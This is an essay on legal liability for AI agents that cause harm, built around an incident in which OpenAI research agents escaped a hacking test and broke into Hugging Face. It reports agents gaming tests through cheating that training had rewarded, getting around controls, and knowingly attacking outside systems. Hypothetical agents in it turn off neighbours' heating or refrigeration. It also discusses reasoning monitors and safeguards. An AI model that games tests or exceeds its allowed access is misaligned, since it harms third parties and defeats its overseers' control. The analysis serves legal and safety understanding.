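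Calling the agents rogue can also help a claimant. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a lawsuit over the attack accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in rogue agents that it knew were "running amok". Although "rogue" suggests that the escape in July was unavoidable, it also makes OpenAI look worse for leaving the tests running in June.

### Whether a precaution would have stopped it

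If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for carelessness, it would also have to show that more care would have prevented the break-in. Bathaee expected claimants to fail at this step, but OpenAI's own investigation suggests that such proof is easier to provide for today's agents.

OpenAI could give a useful explanation without tracing the model's inner workings. Agents were trying to cheat on tests they could not pass honestly. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks among the 898 in the main hacking test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during the run.

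OpenAI then tested what its missing safeguards would have done. With the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT when customers use it, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Even if nobody knows why a model behaved as it did, the developer can rerun it with a safeguard turned on. The claimant can use the results to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm.

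These results have weaknesses. OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation, using what it had learned about the attack, so the version it had in June might have missed more. A model may also behave differently in a rerun, especially if other agents influenced it the first time. OpenAI would argue that it had good reason to turn off certain safeguards, because it can learn little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try.

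That argument applies much less to monitoring. A system that reads the agents' reasoning and pages an engineer does not stop the agents from doing their best on the test. OpenAI already monitored most of the coding agents its employees used in this way, so extending the monitoring to a test designed to provoke hacking seems to require little extra work. In Hand's terms, the burden was so small that a court could decide OpenAI should have borne it without knowing the exact probability of harm.

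### What outsiders still cannot see

An outsider could not have run any of these tests. OpenAI locked away the internal model after the incident, and only a few of its employees had used it before then. American discovery rules allow one side to test or sample the other's electronic materials, so a court could order supervised experiments. A developer would probably object that the experiments threatened its trade secrets and security. A claimant who has solved the technical problem of causation in principle might still lose because she cannot get access to the model.

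Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything the public knows about the incident comes from a few accounts, most of them written by the companies or by people the companies invited in. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research wrote an independent report, but they did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries, and some of them can demand documents.

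Without a known victim, there might have been no record of the incident. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. A person harmed by an undisclosed test may not know whom to sue.

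Ordinary legal practice can add to the opacity. OpenAI retained technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its outside counsel. Many companies do this after a breach, partly because it may keep the experts' work out of discovery. But after a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

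### The lawsuit over the attack

Hugging Face's chief executive said at the end of July that the company would not sue at that time, but on 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems.

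LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. It is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, as the nonprofits in the November case later did, and says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI from accessing other people's systems without authorisation, including through its agents, and does not ask for damages.

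The hardest part of LASST's argument is the word "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two versions of the argument. One is that the agents themselves knowingly broke in. Some of their written reasoning supports this in the everyday sense of the word, since agents described the attack as unauthorised while carrying it out. But a judge would have to accept that software can have the state of mind that a criminal statute requires. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that he doubted courts were ready for that.

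The other version is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". This avoids the question about machines, but the dates in the table only partly support it. Staff knew in May and June that agents were getting around controls, and OpenAI restarted the tests after agents had taken over a server. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone at the company knew in advance that agents would attack Hugging Face. Under the US Supreme Court's usual definition, wilful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so misjudging an alert is closer to carelessness.

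LASST must therefore prove something harder than Hugging Face would need to prove for a negligence claim. If LASST loses on this point, the ruling won't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court had not ruled on it by early October.

### Tests before release and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says some lawyers think this exemption puts the same tests outside the Act.

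The argument is fairly strong for the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 models, although the tested agents had fewer safeguards than the customer version. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could say that the test met this description once agents reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" means planned trials outside a laboratory.

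A company that avoided the Act in this way would not be protected from injury claims. The exemption applies only to the duties the Act creates, so national courts would still apply their own negligence rules to a test that damaged somebody's property.

### What California's AB 316 takes away

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

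The law would prevent a company in California from arguing, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own conduct. It applies to both developers and deployers, so neither the developer nor the property company in the cold-store case could blame the agent's independence.

But AB 316 does not make either of them liable. It lets defendants offer evidence on "causation or foreseeability" and on the "comparative fault" of other people. The developer could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it. It could still argue that nobody would have expected the agent to do it, that the missing test would not have caught the fault, and that the property company gave the agent far too much access. Bathaee identified the first two arguments, and the third is the ordinary one that somebody else is to blame.

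LASST still has to prove knowledge, which AB 316 does not establish. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 doesn't apply, because the law concerns harm to the claimant and the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. LASST would then have to persuade the court that its diverted staff time counts as harm.

Even so, the law may make a practical difference. Defense lawyers could no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, and would have to address what people at the company could have expected and done. That is close to the shift in focus Nguyen and colleagues want. How much the law helps claimants will depend on whether judges let defendants recast the barred argument as one about foreseeability.

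### When the accident itself is evidence

A claimant who can't find out what went wrong can sometimes ask a court to infer carelessness from the accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He had no evidence of what the people inside had done, but the judges let him win because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

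American courts usually ask whether accidents of this kind normally result from negligence, and whether the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In California, if the claimant shows both, the defendant must then produce evidence that it was careful.

The July incident would easily satisfy the second condition, because OpenAI ran its own models on its own computers and no customer was involved. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because nobody has as much experience with escaped agents as people had with flour barrels. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, which could mean that both companies were careless or that such accidents sometimes happen even to careful companies. As developers gain experience and containment improves, carelessness should become easier to infer.

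The cold-store owner would have more trouble proving that the developer had control, since the property company chose the agent's task and gave it network access. She could cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The California Supreme Court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses together, partly because they knew what had happened and he had no way of knowing. Courts have seldom extended the decision far beyond medicine, but its reasoning fits the case of someone harmed by two companies that have all the logs.

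Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine would extend the same kind of inference to AI models.

### Europe's new rules of evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. The Directive also makes defect and causation easier to prove.

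A court can address organisational opacity by ordering the company to disclose relevant evidence, if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the company to present complicated material in a form people can understand. If the company does not disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective.

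A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption covers technical opacity. Even after disclosure, a claimant may face excessive difficulty proving her case because the technology is so complex. In that case, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and explain that the claimant need not show how the AI system's particular features make her case harder to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

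Companies also keep a "state-of-the-art" defence. A developer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it marketed the product or while the product was still under its control. The test is based on the best knowledge available, whether or not the developer had it. Countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product under certain conditions.

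The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could explain it. A developer that has repeatedly watched its agent turn off other people's equipment has discovered the defect, even if it doesn't know the cause. The same is true if its system card described the behaviour before the sale.

### One claim with and without the presumptions

Suppose a developer sells its building-control agent in Germany in 2027. One January night the agent turns off the heating in a neighbouring flat, and an elderly tenant is hospitalised. Her losses come to €60,000. The Directive covers her because she is an individual with a physical injury.

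The building's logs prove that the agent sent the command. The developer blames the property company for connecting the two heating systems and telling the agent to cut every unnecessary load. The tenant's expert runs the agent 1,000 times in a simulated building, and the agent turns off a neighbour's equipment 12 times. After hearing everyone, the judge thinks it 65% likely that a defect in the agent caused the shutdown.

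Without the presumptions, she would probably lose. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, and 65% leaves too much doubt. The same evidence would be enough in Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. The presumptions therefore matter most in countries that set a high standard of proof.

With them, the German judge can find that the claim is too technically difficult for the claimant to prove fully and that a defect is likely. The developer then has to prove that something else caused the shutdown. The claimant might not need to show even that much, because turning off a stranger's heating looks like an obvious malfunction. The judge can also presume a defect if the developer refuses to hand over the agent's logs.

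The presumptions could also make a developer pay for accidents it did not cause. Suppose 100 tenants bring identical claims, and the agent really was defective in 65 of them:

| | Developer pays |
|---|---|
| No presumptions | €0 |
| Presumptions, and the developer rebuts nothing | €6 million |
| Presumptions, and the developer rebuts the 35 unfounded claims | €3.9 million |

The last figure equals the harm that the agent's defects caused. The developer can get close to that figure only by keeping good records of what its agents did and why, so the presumptions give it a reason to reduce both kinds of opacity. Without the presumptions, the developer would be better off with poor records.

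The developer could still try the state-of-the-art defence. That would probably fail here, because the behaviour appeared 12 times in 1,000 runs of a fairly simple simulation. If the fault appeared only once in 10 million tasks, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer could then argue more credibly that nobody could have discovered the defect, although the tenant could reply that developers already run tests on an enormous scale.

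### Businesses outside the Directive

Neither Hugging Face nor the cold-store owner could use these rules, which protect only individuals. The Directive also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, which would exclude OpenAI's internal research model.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that could have helped businesses, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in certain cases would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

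Businesses therefore depend on national law, which sometimes helps them. In a 1968 case, a German farmer lost thousands of chickens after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault, because it could see inside its own factory and the farmer could not. A cold-store owner in Germany could ask a court to apply the same rule to an AI developer, but she would first have to prove, without the Directive's presumptions, that the agent was defective and that the defect ruined her stock.

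## Whether national security can block a claim

The armed forces use the model behind the cold-store agent, and the developer says that a large award against it would hurt the country. Even if that is true, a judge cannot dismiss the owner's claim for that reason alone. The developer needs a legal rule that makes the government's interest a defence. American law has a few such rules, and most of them protect a company only for doing what the government told it to do.

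A company might persuade Congress that America will fall behind China unless developers get lighter rules. A court would still not have to accept national security as a defense to an injury claim unless Congress passed a law making it one.

### Security as a reason for lighter rules

OpenAI made the political argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company proposed that developers who shared their knowledge and models with the federal government should get relief from state AI bills in return. It had counted 781 such bills. It also called the freedom to train on copyrighted works a matter of national security, arguing that Chinese developers would train on them anyway. Relief from new state bills would not by itself end ordinary negligence claims, which rest mostly on older, judge-made law.

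The copyright argument reached a court on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The department warned that rules which make it much harder to build an American AI industry "threaten national security". It used this warning to support a broad reading of fair use, an existing defence in copyright law. The judge is free to disagree with that reading, and fair use does not apply to an injured person's negligence claim.

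Security also featured in an attempt to relax antitrust law, which can penalise rival companies for agreeing to hold back their products. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a House proposal from June, shows what such an exemption might contain. It would let companies share information about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control and theft by hostile countries. It would also let them agree to delay a release if they first told the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission.

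Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Whatever the motive, a company that relied on Latta's text would have to prove its good faith, and the text covers only antitrust claims, so the cold-store owner could still sue. The exemption might even help her, because a developer whose rivals had told it about a fault would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen it. But the public could not see the notices that companies sent to the government, so outsiders would find it harder to learn which dangers the companies had discussed.

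These episodes fit Khlaaf and West's complaint that the race with China serves as an excuse for weaker safety checks, but none gave a developer a defence to an injury claim.

### Building what the government ordered

In April 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

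In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can block this kind of claim. Congress lets people sue the federal government when its employees are careless, but not over decisions that involve official discretion, such as how much safety to give up for a more effective military helicopter. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that lawsuits against manufacturers would still make the government pay for those decisions, because contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk.

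The contractor has to meet three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defence to features that an official considered. Scalia added the third because a manufacturer would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers it knew about, since telling the government might lose it the contract and staying silent would carry no penalty.

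A warning is therefore unusually valuable to a military contractor if the contractor gives it to the people choosing the design and they go ahead anyway. But the contractor has to warn only of dangers it already knows about. A developer that never ran a test has nothing to report, so the defence gives it no reason to look for dangers.

Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. A contractor that played more than a minimal part in the design would have had to tell the government about the risks and any safer alternatives the contractor could reasonably be expected to know of, then get clear permission to proceed. The Court thought this would discourage contractors from helping with designs. The rule would have applied to almost every AI developer, because developers make most of the design decisions about their models.

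Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that contractors had lobbied Congress for years for such a defence without getting one. He also objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. That objection is particularly relevant to AI, since few procurement officers can judge how a model will behave.

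### A custom military model and an ordinary chatbot

Suppose the Navy orders a special version of the building-control agent for a base next to the cold store. The base must keep its radars running during an attack, so the contract lets the agent cut power to anything else without waiting for human approval. The developer warns in writing that the agent might reach equipment outside the base. Navy engineers discuss the risk and keep the requirement. One night the agent turns off the cold store's refrigerators.

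| What the owner complains about | What the Navy approved | Likely result under *Boyle* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should have waited for a person's approval | Acting without approval, despite the warning | Claim barred |
| The developer installed an update without testing it | Nothing about testing updates | Claim goes ahead |
| The agent ignored a limit on its network access | The limit | Claim goes ahead, because the agent did not conform |
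| Training had taught the agent to break into other systems to save power | Only a target for saving power | Claim probably goes ahead |

The last row resembles an example Scalia gave. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide that capacity and still include a safety feature required by state law. The two duties do not conflict, so there is no reason for federal law to displace state law.

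Much of a model's behaviour is like the unspecified parts of the air conditioner. Engineers can give the Navy drawings of a hatch to approve, but no comparable drawings exist for the habits a model picks up in training. A developer that says it cannot explain its model therefore undermines its claim that the government approved the model's behaviour. It could reply that the Navy knew such models were unpredictable and accepted the risk. A court would then have to decide whether accepting a general risk counts as approving "reasonably precise" specifications, and the wording suggests that it does not.

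A developer has even less protection when an agency buys a standard chatbot. Scalia wrote that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. A person harmed by the public version of a chatbot has an even clearer claim, because the government's purchase has nothing to do with her.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's group of models for national security users, is somewhere between the two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If officials specified that difference, Anthropic could argue that *Boyle*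 barred a claim that a safeguard should have intervened. A claim about a fault that both versions share would look more like a claim about a stock helicopter.

If the defence succeeds, the cold-store owner may have nobody left to sue, because the Navy's choice of design would normally count as a discretionary decision, and she could not recover from the government for it.

### What changed for battlefield contractors

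On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted Nayeb before he could reach a larger crowd, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Nayeb had built the bomb with borrowed tools that he did not need for his job. On the day of the attack, he walked around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour.

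Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the claim arose from combat activities under military command, even though Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the military had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Hencely can now continue his lawsuit but still has to prove his case.

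Before this ruling, some federal courts let a contractor working closely with troops in combat defeat nearly any injury claim by pointing to that setting. The contractor now has to identify a military order or authorisation that conflicts with the care state law requires. Suppose a developer's engineers run a targeting model at a base and skip a check that the military told them to perform. If the model then misidentifies a soldier, the soldier can sue the developer. If a commander had ordered the engineers to switch off the check, the developer would have a much better defence.

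The ruling may also weaken the defence away from the battlefield. Thomas described *Boyle* as protecting a contractor when the government directed it to do "the very thing" at issue in the lawsuit. A claimant could cite this description against a developer that designed a model itself and then got an official to approve it. However, the Court left *Boyle*'s three conditions in place, and *Boyle* allowed for designs that came from the contractor.

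Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent that a trial would inevitably require judging the military's decisions. Fluor planned to blame the military for the bombing. It would probably challenge the decision to give a former Taliban member access to the base, and might cross-examine commanders about it. Since nobody can sue the Army for its share, Fluor could also end up paying compensation for the Army's mistakes. That would be unfair to Fluor, but barring the lawsuit would prevent Hencely from getting compensation for Fluor's mistakes. Thomas replied that Congress can protect contractors and has done so before.

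### Whether government testing counts as approval

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A developer whose model later hurt someone might tell a court that the government had tested the model.

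This would not satisfy *Boyle*. The announcement mentions measurement, research and "voluntary product improvements", but no power to approve a model or stop its release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so the model the government tests may differ from the one customers use. A model built for the public is also not equipment that the government ordered.

The tests could still matter as ordinary evidence. A developer could cite them to show that it had taken care, and the jury would decide how much weight to give them. If CAISI had found the fault and the developer had released the model anyway, the claimant would cite the tests against the developer.

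A developer would have a better argument if the government were both its tester and its customer. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a contractor had sold the government replacement parts with a design defect. Officials didn't know about the defect when they approved the specifications, but they did when they bought the parts. The appeals court held that buying the parts with this knowledge was enough for the defence to protect the contractor. So if CAISI told the Pentagon about a fault in a model and the Pentagon kept ordering it, the developer might have a defence against a soldier whom the fault injured. It would have no such defence against the cold-store owner, because her neighbour bought the ordinary version.

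Compulsory review could look more like approval. Faegre Drinker reports that a bill from Senator Warner would require developers to submit to National Security Agency review and penalise those that refused. Even formal approval does not automatically bar injury claims, as the drug case *Wyeth v. Levine* showed. But approval did bar claims over a heart catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), because the law on medical devices expressly displaces state requirements. Whether approval blocked victims' claims would therefore depend more on the wording of any AI testing law than on how thorough the tests were.

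### When the evidence is secret

CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, so the cold-store owner might learn that test results exist but be unable to read them. Classification alone does not end a lawsuit. To keep the results out of the case altogether, the government can claim the state secrets privilege. The head of the responsible department has to make the claim personally, and the developer cannot make it.

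If the judge accepts the secrecy claim, neither side can use the secret evidence. The case usually continues without it, and the owner can still rely on the agent's logs, the developer's tests and its engineers' testimony if these do not expose the secret. But the judge will dismiss the case if the owner cannot prove it without the secret, if the developer needs the secret for a valid defence, or if a trial would carry too great a risk of exposing it.

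Weapons makers have benefited from this rule. In 1987 an Iraqi missile attack on the USS *Stark* killed 37 sailors, and some of the families sued the companies behind the ship's Phalanx gun system, which was supposed to shoot missiles down. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), because the families could not prove a defect without military secrets about how the system worked. The family of someone killed by a faulty targeting model could lose for the same reason, even if the developer had been careless.

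The leading case on the privilege shows how the privilege can hide carelessness. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and three of the dead were civilians. Their widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it to a judge, and the widows settled for less than a lower court had awarded them. When the report became public decades later, it contained little or nothing about the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required.

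Officials do not use the privilege lightly. Alito, quoting an earlier decision, called it "the option of last resort", though he noted that the government had not ruled out using it in Hencely's case. The government would have little reason to use it in a case about spoiled stock and a commercial agent, but far more if the evidence described how a model attacks power grids or helps to design a pathogen. People harmed by the most dangerous capabilities might therefore find it hardest to prove their claims.

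### Acting under a government order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to orders for national defence. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying with an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to compel the company to provide the model without those limits. If he had done so and an autonomous weapon running Claude had killed a bystander, Anthropic could have argued that section 707 barred any claim that it should have kept its restrictions. A rival that had agreed to the same use voluntarily would have had a weaker defence.

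A claim that the developer trained the model carelessly before the order was issued would be harder to block. The outcome is less clear if an order set a delivery date and the developer skipped a safety test to meet it. The developer would argue that skipping the test resulted indirectly from the order, and the victim would reply that the developer could have asked for more time. Section 707's broad wording helps the developer more than *Boyle* would, because the section does not require the government to have considered the dangerous feature.

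Section 707 still requires an order. In 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to keep meat plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic. Families of Tyson Foods workers who had died sued the company, which argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been acting under federal direction. An appeals court disagreed in 2021, finding that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not turned it into a federal agent. That ruling concerned which court should hear the cases, not section 707, but a developer that joined a voluntary testing programme would face a similar objection, that the government had encouraged it to take part but had not ordered it to.

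### Certified anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress feared that companies would not sell security technology if a single attack could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 therefore lets the Department of Homeland Security protect products that help prevent or respond to terrorism. The basic protection, called designation, limits what the seller owes to the amount of insurance the department requires, and rules out punitive damages. Certification adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to the department.

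Certification involves much more than CAISI's testing, because the department must review the product's design and decide that it will work as intended and is safe to use. But the protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism. If a certified AI scanner at a stadium misses a terrorist's bomb, the spectators' claims against its developer will almost certainly fail. The Act does not apply if the scanner mistakes an umbrella for a rifle when there is no attack and a guard injures the umbrella's owner, and it would not cover the cold-store case either.

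Companies may try to apply the Act beyond its intended scope. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts fired on a music festival, killing dozens of people. MGM asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred claims against it, because the festival security company's services were certified under it. The victims' lawyers objected that the government had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed to settle for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

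### Whether companies would refuse the work

The case for these defences is that companies might otherwise refuse urgent public work, or charge far more for it. Vaccine manufacturers did refuse in 1976, when the government wanted to immunise the whole country against swine flu. Insurers would not cover them, and they would not supply the vaccine without cover. Alito made a similar argument about contractors in combat, who might hesitate over an order if they worried about how a jury would judge it years later.

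Victims can still be compensated even if a company needs protection. In the swine flu case, Congress let injured people sue the government instead of the manufacturers. In the earlier invented example, a developer that left a fault alone expected to pay $400,000 a year in damages. If the Navy needed the product with that fault, the developer could add $400,000 to its price. Immunity would save the Navy that money by leaving victims with the loss. If the Navy instead promised to pay any damages, it would spend the same $400,000 on average, the developer would face no risk and the victims would still get paid. A 1958 law already lets the Pentagon make such promises to contractors for unusually hazardous work.

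Moving claims to the government helps victims only if the government gives up its immunity. Congress also redirected claims against contractors that had helped test nuclear weapons to the government. Soldiers and others who blamed the tests for their illnesses then lost in court, because the government was still immune from claims over discretionary decisions, including those about the tests. Congress set up a separate compensation scheme for some of these people in 1990.

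There is little evidence that AI developers are refusing government work for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic accepted a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its later refusal concerned how the military would use Claude. Hegseth told the company at the February meeting that he had "many other vendors to choose from", though he was negotiating and had a reason to exaggerate. Such refusals could become more likely if the government wanted a model for work in which one error might cause billions of dollars of damage.

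### A security claim in front of a judge

Hegseth and President Trump declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain in late February and early March 2026, rather than using the Defense Production Act against it. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, which then sued.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models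 after delivery, which the government had since backed away from. Officials had also kept negotiating a contract with the company they portrayed as a saboteur. Lin concluded that they were punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

Lin declared the actions unlawful, set them aside and prohibited the government from enforcing them, but this was not a damages case and she awarded Anthropic no money. The government was also the defendant, whereas in an injury case a company would be using the security argument against a victim. The ruling shows that a judge can test a security claim when the government has to put its reasons on the record. It is a much weaker guide to state secrets cases, where the judge may never see the evidence.

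Another court deferred far more to the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a related designation under a different law (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still pending in November.

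The two courts also viewed technical opacity differently. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Lin did not accept opacity as a reason to single out Anthropic. At the Washington hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a developer argues in an injury case that nobody can predict its model, the Pentagon may cite that argument as a reason to buy from someone else.

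## What experiments show about whom people blame

Unless a judge lets a security claim end the case, an American jury usually decides who was at fault and to what degree. To study how ordinary people make such judgements, psychologists give them short stories, called vignettes, about AI accidents and ask whom they blame.

### How much blame the machine gets

People do blame machines, but often not very much. In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI 8% and the company 35% on average. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. With each extra point, the AI's share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's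 fell by 3.0.

People who see minds in machines may differ in other ways, so Joo then varied how the AI was described. In the third study, 101 people read about a video company's AI that had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Half were told that the AI was named Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They assigned the AI 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% among those who read about an unnamed AI, and assigned the company 23%, compared with 29%. Both effects are fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. They are statistically significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in one direction.

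In the second study, 163 people rated each party's blame separately, with no fixed total. An AI described as having a dog and a favourite film got more blame than a plain one (3.0 versus 2.4 out of 7), but the company's score did not fall. It rose from 5.6 to 6.0, which could be chance. Making the AI seem human therefore reduced the company's blame only when people had to divide a fixed amount of blame between the parties.

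An agent that chooses its own methods can attract much more blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people rated the blame that the user and the AI deserved, each from 0 to 100:

| What happened | User's blame | AI's blame |
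|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The gap between user and AI was large in the first case (0.96 standard deviations) and about half that in the other two.

Another of their experiments, with 159 people, added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. People saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Mentioning the developer lowered people's ratings of the user as a cause but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

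Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between participants' judgements of the developer that ignored its tests and the one that never ran them. If jurors think the same way, a developer gains no sympathy by not looking for faults. But the user ordered a crime in the first case and only asked for money in the second, which could have hidden a difference in how people saw the developer.

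### Delegating to a machine

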